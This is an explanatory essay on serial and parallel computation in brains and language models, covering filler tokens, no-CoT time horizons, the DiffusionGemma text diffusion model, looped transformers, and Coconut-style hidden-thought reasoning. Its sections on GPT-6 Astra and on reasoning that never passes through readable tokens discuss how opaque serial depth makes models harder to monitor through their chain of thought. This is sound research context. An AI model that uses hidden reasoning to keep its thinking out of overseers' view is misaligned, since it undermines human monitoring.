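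Evans and Stanovich responded to such criticism in 2013 by dropping most of the list. They kept one defining difference: whether the thinking depends on working memory, which holds a few items while a person uses them. This narrower version is easier to defend and is also the closest to the distinction between parallel and serial computation. A person holding 1,410 in mind while computing 282 carries a result from one step to a later one, much as a model does when it writes a chain of thought.

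### The 100-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the speed of neurons to estimate how many steps fast thinking can involve. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people can recognize a picture or understand a short phrase in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds per step, that leaves time for

500 ms ÷ 5 ms = 100 steps

one after another. Programs of the time needed millions of steps for tasks like these and still did them badly. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called this "remarkably small number" of steps the most obvious constraint on theories of how the brain organizes thinking. If the brain has only 100 steps, it must do a great deal in each one.

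The argument is convincing for quick acts of recognition, but not for everything the brain does. Someone who thinks about a problem for ten minutes has time for 120,000 steps of the same length. The argument also doesn't establish how many steps a machine should use, because electronic components are about a million times faster than neurons.

### Why people deliberate one step at a time

The best evidence that slow thinking is serial comes from experiments in which people do two simple tasks at nearly the same time. They might press a key to show whether a tone was high or low, then name a letter. When the letter follows the tone closely, people take longer to name it. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

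The usual explanation divides each task into perceiving, choosing a response and moving, and assumes that people can choose only one response at a time. Suppose these stages take 150, 200 and 100 milliseconds, so that either task alone takes 450. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person finishes perceiving it 200 milliseconds after the tone but is busy choosing a response to the tone until 350. Choosing a response to the letter is therefore delayed by 150 milliseconds, and naming it takes 600 instead of 450.

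This explanation predicts that making the letter harder to see will add almost nothing to the response time when the letter closely follows the tone, because the person perceives the letter during the wait anyway. Harold Pashler and James Johnston found this pattern in the 1980s. But the bottleneck may not be absolute. In 2001 Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported that, after practice, some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no delay. Psychologists disagree about whether these people were choosing both responses at once or had become so quick that the two choices rarely overlapped.

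Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that the same restriction applies to thinking in general. People at a party follow one conversation and lose the others, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. They also estimate that human behavior carries only about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A champion who memorized a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds had to distinguish about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, which takes about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. The other activities they list range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, while the light-sensitive cones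 of one eye can take in about 1.6 billion.

The figure measures only the information that changes the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, so pressing the same key harder adds nothing. It doesn't measure the computation behind an action. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and picks one of 32 moves produces 5 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second, however many positions they examined. A language model does billions of operations to choose a single token. The low rate is therefore compatible with either serial or parallel thinking, and the two-task experiments are much better evidence of a serial bottleneck.

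Nobody knows why the bottleneck exists. Zheng and Meister suggest it exists because brains evolved to steer a body, which can be in only one place and make one movement at a time. Another suggestion comes from work on Soar, a model of general intelligence that researchers have developed for decades and that runs on a single processor core. In *thinking about parallel computing for thinking*, scijones speculates that the parts of any coherent mind must eventually agree on one sequence of events, so some of the work would have to be serial.

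### The argument from the brain to AI

People sometimes argue that AI needs more parallelism because the brain is parallel. The argument needs several premises, and they are not equally good.

Much of the brain works in parallel during perception. The retina sends out about a million signals at once, and the first visual area of the cortex processes them in some 10,000 modules of about 100,000 neurons each. But the two-task experiments suggest that people make deliberate choices one at a time.

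A second premise, that parallelism makes the brain intelligent, is uncertain, because parallelism may only be how evolution got quick reactions out of slow parts. A machine that has to compute a sine in two steps needs an enormous table of answers, but with 200 steps it needs almost no memory. Some of the brain's parallelism may be a similar substitute for speed, and a designer with much faster components wouldn't have to copy it.

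The argument also assumes that AI systems are less parallel than the brain, and by a crude count they are. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If neurons fire about twice a second, about 10¹² signals cross synapses in 5 milliseconds, several hundred times the 1.6 billion operations in one layer of DeepSeek's larger model. But at 20 milliseconds per token, a 61-layer model gets through about 15 layers in those 5 milliseconds, which narrows the gap. A signal crossing a synapse may also do more or less computation than one multiplication.

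Even if all three premises were true, they would support wide networks mainly for recognition and quick judgment, where current models are already very wide. They would not show that a long proof can do without a long chain of steps, because people need one too. But the human bottleneck isn't a reason to avoid parallel reasoning either. Zheng and Meister point out that a chess player who could explore many lines of play at once would have a powerful advantage, and chess programs already do this. (The brain's low energy use is a separate argument, and concerns hardware more than reasoning.)

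### Turning slow search into fast judgment

Practice turns some of a chess player's slow calculation into quick recognition, and training can do something similar for a neural network. The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

AlphaGo Zero's network looked at a position and gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search program then used the network to explore 1,600 continuations and counted how often it tried each first move. These counts were usually better than the network's probabilities, because exploring a promising move could reveal a good reply by the opponent. The training program adjusted the network to predict both the search's counts and the winner of the game. This improved the network and therefore the next searches, which gave the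 network better targets to learn from. The strongest version repeated this over 29 million games in 40 days.

The researchers then tested the trained network with and without search. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the raw network, which played the move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts the players' results, which here means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the raw network was almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, rated 3,144, which had used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui. Training had put a lot of the benefit of search into one forward pass, but searching during play still added more than 2,000 Elo points.

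In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess program, would evaluate moves in 10 million games. Without looking ahead, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games. Yuntian Deng and colleagues similarly trained a model to answer without written reasoning by gradually removing steps from its chain of thought. The model solved more than half of the GSM8K school math problems this way, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026). Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta found that this kind of training worked for several tasks but not for complex mathematical reasoning.

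### What language models can do without writing

Researchers measure a language model's fast judgment by making it answer at once. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 fairly easy competition math problems. Each prompt began with ten solved examples, and the model had to give a number immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, compared with about 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

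Greenblatt also tried adding meaningless text between the problem and the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. These filler tokens give the model more positions at which to compute but no more layers, so they test the effect of extra width without extra depth. Opus 4.5's score rose to 51%, and repeating the problem five times had the same effect. With the repeats, it solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong high school student three to four minutes. It correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but not the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (8).

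The ability to benefit from filler tokens is fairly new. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, both from 2023 or earlier, gained nothing from them, according to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 newer models on problems with five to seven arithmetic operations, and the gains varied widely. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 57%, but none of the seven models with openly available weights gained more than 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 62% to 92%, though its interface doesn't let researchers start the answer themselves, which may have biased the result. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% without filler, so this test can no longer measure the limits of the best models.

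Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens inside two open models at the filler positions. One task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten and carbon. The first number showed up in the model's internal vectors at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, it had often found both numbers but not added them.

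On another task, DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of small systems of equations correctly without filler and 61% with it. With filler, the intermediate results appeared in the same order through the layers as without it, but were spread over more positions. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the process looks more like an ordinary forward pass with extra room than like a written chain of thought. To check that the model used these results, they replaced the stored keys and values at the filler positions with those from a different problem. The answer to that other problem then rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's likely outputs.

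However, some of the benefit has a source other than work on the question. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from reading the question, and filler still helped.

Researchers also summarize such tests as a time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. On a collection of short-answer tests without chain of thought (no-CoT), GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of 3 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested in September 2026, was too good for this method to work well. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the tests, and a simple fit to the short-answer results gave 2.5 hours with almost no upper limit. When the researchers added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

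A commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of real tasks that take people two to four hours, and that the data show only a time horizon above about 8 minutes. The objection is fair because the imaginary failures largely determine the upper limit. The increase itself is harder to dispute. Astra scored 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated a time horizon of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The group behind the tests had earlier forecast that models would reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*.

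Human working time is a poor measure of serial steps, though. Someone may spend half an hour looking for an idea that a model recognizes at once, while a short riddle can require several facts in order. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 questions, most of them riddles of this kind. One starts from a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in his surname. The model has to identify the inventor, count the letters and then find the element. Subramani made the question longer by describing the city less and less directly, and compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

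| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani ran each question 20 to 50 times, and neither model wrote any reasoning. Astra can clearly chain more facts than Sol, but it becomes unreliable on questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. This is consistent with a limit on the number of dependent steps, although some of the facts are also obscure.

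OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to greater general intelligence. Subramani finds this unconvincing and suspects the improvement comes from Astra's looped design, which runs some layers more than once. Astra's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation it can do without passing through a step people can read, is apparently no more than about twice that of GPT-4. But a loop can return a whole vector, not just one token, to earlier layers, where the model has another chance to look up a fact. Comparing Astra with Sol can't test this explanation, because the two models may also differ in size and training.

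## Writing many tokens at once: text diffusion models

Ordinary decoding runs a full forward pass for every token, even when the next ten are easy to guess. Text diffusion models avoid this by refining many tokens at once. The idea comes from image generators, which start with random pixels and remove the noise a little at a time.

The clearest example is DiffusionGemma, which Google released with open weights in June 2026. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) explains that Google made it by retraining Gemma 4 26B, a conventional model that uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. The retraining used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training. The two models are the same size and have almost the same design, so comparing them gives a good idea of what a model gains and loses by writing in parallel.

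### How DiffusionGemma fills a canvas

The retraining used stretches of 256 tokens of ordinary text. Software replaced a random share of the tokens in each stretch with other tokens from the vocabulary, and the model learned to predict the originals. The share varied from almost none to almost all, so the model trained on everything from nearly finished text to nearly pure noise.

To answer a question, the model first processes the prompt in parallel, as any transformer does. The software then fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens. Each round begins with one forward pass over the whole canvas, in which every position can use information from all the others, including later ones. The model then gives a probability for every possible token at every position.

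The software draws a token for each position from these probabilities, then ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability. Starting with the lowest-entropy position, it keeps tokens until their entropies add up to about 0.1 and replaces the rest with random tokens. If the model gave the most likely token 99.9% at every position and the remaining 0.1% to one alternative, the software would keep 13 tokens in that round. At 99%, it would keep only 2. Later rounds can still change the tokens it keeps.

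For each position, the model also passes itself an average of the likely tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If two words are both likely at a position, this average can carry information about both, even though the token there has become random again.

The rounds stop when the average entropy is below 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same two rounds in a row. The limit is 48 rounds, but *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number at 12 to 16. The software then freezes the canvas, adds it to the text and starts the next canvas. A 1,000-token answer takes four canvases, or about 50 forward passes one after another instead of 1,000.

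Because later positions can influence earlier ones, the model can correct the start of an answer after working out the rest. Google's researchers asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², giving the answer first and the reasoning after it. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to −15 in the next round and then to −25 as it filled in the reasoning further along the canvas. It finished in five rounds.

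### Why separate draws may not fit together

Suppose a sentence ends with the name of a city, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. The model correctly gives "New" and "Los" 50% each at one position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each at the next. But the software draws the two words independently, so it produces "New Angeles" a quarter of the time and "Los York" another quarter.

A second round fixes this. At 50%, each position has an entropy of 0.69, far above the limit of 0.1, so if the rest of the canvas is settled, DiffusionGemma's software keeps only one of the two words. If it keeps "New", the model gives "York" a probability of nearly 100% in the next forward pass. The sentence comes out right, but the two words take two rounds, the same as in ordinary decoding.

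A text therefore needs more rounds when its undecided words depend more on one another. When DiffusionGemma copied information into a rigid format, it finished in two or three rounds because there was little to decide. It averaged 9 rounds on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and 17 on competitive programming.

Each round also takes longer than an ordinary decoding step. On one of Nvidia's H100 chips, a pass over 256 tokens takes 13.6 milliseconds, 3.2 times as long as a pass over one. DiffusionGemma is still faster overall because it produces about 20 tokens per pass, or nearly 1,500 per second. But if every canvas took 48 rounds of the same length, the speed would fall to about 385 tokens per second. At 192 rounds it would be about 98, less than half the speed of Gemma 4 writing one token at a time.

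This was a problem during development. After the first stage of retraining, the model kept improving as the limit on rounds rose to 192, where it settled little more than one token per round. With a limit of 48, it often broke down. In one physics problem, it found the right answer, checked it several times and then wrote closing parentheses until it ran out of space.

A second stage of training rewarded good answers and also taught the model to write in a few rounds what had previously taken it many. Its average score on two difficult tests rose by 10 points, and the number of tokens per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20. The training did this largely by making the model more certain. If a model is 99% sure of "New" and 99% sure of "York", drawing the two words separately produces a mixture such as "New Angeles" only 2% of the time. The model's writing also becomes less varied, and in this example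 it would hardly ever write "Los Angeles".

### Measured speed and quality

*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 and with three other diffusion models: Mercury 2, a commercial model from Inception Labs, and two models with open weights, LLaDA 2.1 Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion. DiffusionGemma, Gemma 4 and Mercury 2 could reason in writing before they answered, but the report doesn't specify whether LLaDA and Nemotron could.

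| Model and way of writing | Competition math (AIME 2026) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, with speculative decoding | 88.3% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 303 |
| DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | 84.2% | 79.8% | 71.4% | 204 |
| DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | 69.1% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 1,479 |
| Mercury 2 | 91.7% | 75.2% | 79.4% | 600 |
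| LLaDA 2.1 Flash (100 billion parameters) | 80.0% | 68.7% | 39.4% | 375 |
| Nemotron Diffusion (14 billion parameters) | 40.0% | 47.0% | 28.6% | 49 |

DiffusionGemma is about five times as fast as Gemma 4 with speculative decoding, but it scores lower on all three tests. The second row shows its scores when it writes one token at a time with the same weights, which separates the effect of diffusion from that of the retraining. Switching to diffusion lowers the math score by 15 points and the programming score by about 2, while the retraining loses 4 points in math and 6 in programming. Some of the loss probably comes from shorter reasoning, which the second training stage encouraged. DiffusionGemma writes about 4,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 7,200 for Gemma 4. With its faster speed, this reduces the average time per answer from about 24 seconds to 3.

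The gap may not be permanent. Google's researchers attribute it partly to the short retraining, the emphasis on speed and a design they adopted from a conventional model. Mercury 2 beats Gemma 4 in math and programming at twice the speed, which shows that a diffusion model can do such work well. But Inception Labs has not published Mercury 2's size, so we can't tell from this comparison whether diffusion lowers quality at a given size.

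The speeds of the other models are only a rough guide. Google's team measured Mercury 2 over the internet, without knowing its hardware, and ran LLaDA on eight newer chips. The team also ran Nemotron with more precise numbers than DiffusionGemma, and the extra precision can make a model up to twice as slow. The test setup may not have suited LLaDA, which scored 80% in competition math but only 45% on the much easier GSM8K.

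DiffusionGemma's advantage also depends on a chip serving few users at once. With one user, a chip spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, and processing 256 tokens at once uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Serving many users at once already keeps those units busy. With about 32 or more simultaneous users, Gemma 4 produces more tokens in total, although Google had not yet optimized DiffusionGemma for such loads. Diffusion better suits someone running a model alone, and Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* reports more than 700 tokens per second on a consumer graphics card.

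### Whether more rounds add serial computation

A diffusion model runs its network many times in sequence, but Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, these repeated runs don't let it solve problems that are too serial for a single forward pass. If one pass can solve only problems in TC0, the class that circuits of constant depth can solve, the whole diffusion process can also solve only problems in TC0, however many rounds it takes.

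The proof relies on how fast diffusion converges. Gen Li and Yuling Yan had shown that after T rounds, the distance between the model's output distribution and the target distribution is at most

c × (d (log T)³ / T + ε √(log T))

where c is a constant, d is the number of dimensions of the set of possible answers, and ε is the network's average error. The length of the problem does not appear in this formula. If d stays bounded and ε is small enough, there is some fixed number of rounds after which the model is right more than half the time, for problems of every length. A fixed number of rounds, each of fixed depth, has a fixed total depth. Many copies can then run side by side and take a majority vote, which removes the remaining errors. Any further rounds only polish an answer that the model has already settled on.

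Experiments with older diffusion models are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues cite one in which language models did about equally well with 32 rounds and with 1,024, and another in which estimates of distances in an image hardly improved when the number of rounds rose from 5 to 100.

The theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. It covers continuous diffusion, which adds random noise to vectors of numbers instead of swapping tokens. The network has to approximate the "score", the direction in which noisy data become more probable, and the dimension of the answer must not grow with the size of the problem. The score condition matters because a network that doesn't have to match any score can carry out any computation. Liu (2025) showed this in *Perfect diffusion is TC0* by constructing a field of forces that pushes a ball around so that its position stores the counters of a simple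 computer. The same paper proved an earlier version of the theorem, for networks that compute the score exactly.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to DiffusionGemma, which works with tokens and writes one canvas after another. A text of 10,000 tokens takes 40 canvases, and each depends on the ones before it, so the number of serial steps grows with the length of the text. As in a chain of thought, the model can write intermediate results on one canvas and use them on the next.

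Within a single canvas, the benefit of extra rounds depends on how the positions to fill are chosen. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) studies models that start from blanks instead of random tokens and fill them in. If the software picks blanks at random and the model predicts each one perfectly, extra rounds add nothing, because the software might pick the final answer first and a perfect model would then have to give it without any intermediate steps.

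The result changes if the model can fill in the easy parts first, for instance by choosing the positions where it is most confident. With about log n rounds and enough space, such a model can solve the cup puzzle, which takes an ordinary chain of thought about n tokens. If the number of rounds can grow as any fixed power of log n, it can solve all the problems in TC. It can also imitate a chain of thought by filling in one position at a time. It has to do roughly this for problems like circuit evaluation, which are probably not in TC, and an ordinary model does it with less computation.

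Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2025) describe the advantage in terms of work and depth in *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*. A diffusion model can run a circuit of depth d in d rounds by writing the outputs of all the gates in a level at once, while the known method for a chain of thought takes one step per gate. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs would take a diffusion model 10 rounds if its canvas had room for all 1,023 sums, which a chain of thought would write one at a time.

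They also show why being able to rewrite tokens helps. Suppose a model has to produce a random string of bits with an even number of 1s. This is an extreme form of the New York problem, because each bit is a fair coin flip until all the others are known. If each round is a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, a model that fills each blank only once can't do this in a fixed number of rounds. A model that can revise its tokens needs only two rounds. In the first, it writes random bits. In the second, it treats the string as a circle and replaces each bit with a 1 if it differs from the next bit and a 0 if it doesn't. The result has an even number of 1s because the original bits change value an even number of times around the circle.

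DiffusionGemma can revise its tokens in this way, but such models are harder to train. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LED*, attribute the difficulty to the model having to learn when tokens should change as well as what they should become. They instead gave a fill-once model a second copy of the text as a draft, which it can rewrite several times before committing any tokens. Across eight tests in math, programming and science, this raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points over standard fill-once training, but it required extra passes.

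In practice, a diffusion model's abilities also depend on its training. DiffusionGemma initially solved none of the Sudoku puzzles in Google's test, although it used about 41 rounds on each. After further training on Sudoku, it solved 84% of them in about 11 rounds. Harder puzzles may still need more rounds. In another group's experiments, which Liu describes, a diffusion model could fill in all the digits of an easy puzzle at once, but it did best on difficult puzzles when it filled in one digit at a time.

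## Reasoning inside the network: loops and hidden thoughts

DiffusionGemma saves serial steps by finalizing about 20 tokens in each pass. Other designs still write one token at a time. Some run the same layers repeatedly before choosing a token, and others carry vectors from one step to the next, either instead of words or alongside them.

People often confuse looping and superposition, two ideas behind these designs, but a model can have either without the other. Looping adds serial depth, because the model takes more steps in order before it outputs a token. Superposition means holding several candidate solutions in one internal vector, so that a single step can advance all of them. In a maze, looping would let a model pass four junctions before it outputs anything, while superposition would let it take one step down every open corridor at once.

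### Running the same layers again

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates looping with a four-layer network. The data pass through the layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so four layers of parameters give a depth of eight. Repeating a layer takes as much arithmetic and time as adding a new one, but it needs no extra parameters and therefore less memory. Training can still process all the positions in a text in parallel, although each pass takes longer.

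The idea is almost as old as the transformer. In 2018 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. In one version, the network also learned when to stop at each position, so a difficult word could get more steps than an easy one. On an English–German translation test, the design scored 0.9 points higher than the ordinary transformer on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. But a single repeated layer has few parameters for the computation it uses. Giving it as many parameters as 24 separate layers would make each repeat take about as much computation as running all 24. Designers of large models mostly kept their layers separate.

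Interest in loops returned when researchers looked for ways for models to reason without writing. In February 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues released Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers read the input, a core of four layers repeats, and two more layers produce the output. With 32 loops, the depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Training used a random number of loops, averaging 32, so that users could later choose how many to run. Each loop also received the original input, to keep the model from drifting from the question. Extra loops helped much more with grade-school math than with simple common-sense questions, where scores soon stopped rising.

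A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), says a looped model of this size performs like a 50-billion-parameter model. Huginn's core has about 1.5 billion parameters, and running it 32 times does take roughly as much arithmetic as running a 50-billion-parameter model, but Huginn's scores were closer to those of ordinary 7-billion-parameter models from a year earlier.

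Ouro, which researchers at ByteDance and several universities released in October 2025, was a larger test. Its two models had 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and ran all their layers four times. The researchers had first tried eight loops, but training became unstable. On many tests the models matched ordinary ones with up to 12 billion parameters. The looping saved memory rather than arithmetic, because running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic as running 10.4 billion once.

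### How much a repeated layer is worth

In 2025, Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues at Google compared looped transformers with ordinary ones. On many reasoning tasks, k layers run L times did almost as well as k × L separate layers, so 12 layers run twice nearly matched 24. The looped models fell further behind at predicting ordinary text and recalling facts.

Ouro's developers found a likely reason. They trained small models on invented biographies and measured how many facts each one could store. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per parameter, so running the layers again added no room for facts. But the looped models were better at tasks that required combining stored facts. Repeating a layer thus seems to add steps to a calculation nearly as well as adding a new layer does.

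No single ratio between the value of looped and new layers can describe both effects. Astral Codex Ten asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to estimate one, measured in generations such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The model answered that doubling the layers by looping would add 0.03 of a generation, and doubling them with new layers would add 0.25. These figures are a chatbot's guesses rather than measurements, and they agree with the experiments only in that new layers are worth more overall.

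More loops also leave less computation for written reasoning. For about the same computation, a model with a depth of 120 layers can write 1,000 tokens, and one looped to a depth of 240 can write 500. Both run 120,000 layers in sequence. The looped model can do longer calculations before it has to compress the result into a token, while the shallower model writes down twice as many intermediate results to reread later. Written reasoning also has an advantage in training, because the web has many examples of people explaining their reasoning in words but none of reasoning in a model's own vectors.

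### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI appears to have used looping in a leading commercial model, GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, says the news site The Information first reported that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticized that report as alarmist. According to Kahn, they said OpenAI had limited its use of looping, which in effect confirms that Astra uses it.

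Pachocki also wrote that the depth of Astra's computation graph, a map of which operations depend on which results, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4. If it was 120, as Astral Codex Ten supposes for the sake of argument, Astra's depth would be at most 240. A network of 120 layers could reach that depth by running 60 of them three times and the rest once. OpenAI could also have reached it by building 240 separate layers, though that would have attracted much less attention.

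These statements leave out which layers repeat, how often, and how much the loops contribute to Astra's abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, doesn't mention recurrent depth, but it acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the design later.

Astra still writes a chain of thought, so 凤凰网's description of its thinking as completely invisible was also misleading. As the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out, repeated layers add computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do, and don't by themselves remove the written reasoning. A model that does more computation before each token may need fewer tokens, but he expects the same from making a model larger. A loop takes as much arithmetic as the layers it replaces, so it uses less computing power for each prompt, as Kahn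 described, only if the model writes fewer tokens or would otherwise have needed to be larger.

A limit on the depth per token may not limit the unwritten reasoning in a whole answer, depending on which stored results each loop can read. If each loop can read only what the same loop produced for earlier tokens, information can return to an earlier loop only through a written token. But Geiping and colleagues described a way to save memory in Huginn by letting later loops overwrite the stored results of earlier ones. If there is room for five loops and the model runs ten, loop 6 overwrites the results of loop 1, so loop 1 of the next token reads what loop 6 produced for the previous one. The calculation can then grow about five loops longer with every token, and after 100 tokens it may be about 500 loops deep, even though no token went through more than ten. Nothing OpenAI has said suggests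 that Astra works this way, but Pachocki didn't specify in his sentence whether he was counting the depth per token or over a whole answer.

### Thinking in vectors with Coconut

Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2024, lets a model think without choosing tokens. It feeds the vector from the last layer back in as the next input, in place of a word's vector. After a fixed number of these hidden thoughts, the model goes back to writing words and gives its answer.

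The researchers taught this to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in stages. The model first learned from examples with every reasoning step written out. The researchers then replaced the first written step with hidden thoughts, then the first two, and continued until no written steps remained.

On GSM8K, the model got 34% right with hidden thoughts, compared with 43% when it reasoned in writing and 17% when it answered immediately. Coconut did better on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues designed to require search. In a typical puzzle, Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. Coconut solved 97% of these puzzles, compared with 78% for written reasoning, and used less than a third as many steps.

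Each hidden thought is another pass through all 12 of GPT-2's layers, so six thoughts add 72 layers of depth. But a hidden thought, unlike a written word, can also hold several options at once. When Hao and colleagues translated the hidden thoughts into words, several possible next steps seemed to be present together. We can't tell from a better score alone whether the improvement came from the extra depth or from holding several options at once.

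### Searching a graph in superposition

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out what superposition could do in principle by studying a problem called graph reachability. A graph is a set of points, some joined by one-way connections. The model is given a starting point and two possible destinations, only one of which can be reached, and has to say which one.

Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E and E to F, and a separate road leads from H to G. Can a driver who starts at A reach F or G? A model that reasons in writing has to pick a road. If it tries B first, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back and try C, E and F.

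In the construction that Zhu and colleagues use, each place has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The hidden thoughts then develop as follows:

- start: a
- thought 1: (a + b + c)/√3
- thought 2: (a + b + c + d + e)/√5
- thought 3: (a + b + c + d + e + f)/√6

After each thought, the vector is the sum of the vectors for all the places the driver could have reached, scaled to length 1. To answer, the model multiplies the last thought by the vector for each destination. It gets 1/√6, or about 0.41, for F and 0 for G, so it chooses F.

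Two transformer layers are enough for this. The first copies the start and end of each road into one position, so the road from C to E becomes a single item. The second finds the roads that start at any place already in the current thought, and adds the places where they end. A feed-forward stage then removes small errors and gives all the places equal weight.

The model needs at most D hidden thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter, which here means the largest number of roads on the shortest route between any two connected places. For a graph of 1,000 places with a diameter of 10, that is at most 10 hidden thoughts. The best known method for a constant-depth transformer that reasons in writing needs a number of tokens that grows with n², where n is the number of places. For 1,000 places, n² is a million. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs this many tokens, so the advantage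 of hidden thoughts may be smaller.

Superposition saves the time a written chain would spend exploring one branch after another. It doesn't reduce the number of steps the problem requires, so the search still takes three thoughts to reach F, which is three roads from A.

Graph search also suits it especially well, because every branch needs the same simple operation and the answer depends only on which places are in the final sum. If the model were comparing five half-finished proofs, each would need different work, and one vector would have to keep all five separate. The vector's size also limits how many items it can keep separate. A vector of 768 numbers has at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, although a network that tolerates some errors can fit in more items than that.

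Zhu and colleagues also trained models on the task, and the result resembled their construction. A two-layer model with hidden thoughts did better than a 12-layer model that reasoned in writing. Its thoughts contained several reachable places at once, even though the training examples included only the correct route.

### Whether trained models use superposition

These were small models trained from scratch on one kind of puzzle. In *The Illusion of Superposition*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found that the same thing mostly doesn't happen in models that have already learned to write ordinary text.

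Rizvi-Martel and colleagues first tested Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training, on the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The model receives an average of the possible tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of one chosen token. DiffusionGemma passes itself a similar average between rounds, but its developers trained it to use one. When Rizvi-Martel's team repeatedly replaced QwQ-32B's average with the single most likely token, the model's internal vectors hardly changed. Their average similarity was 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

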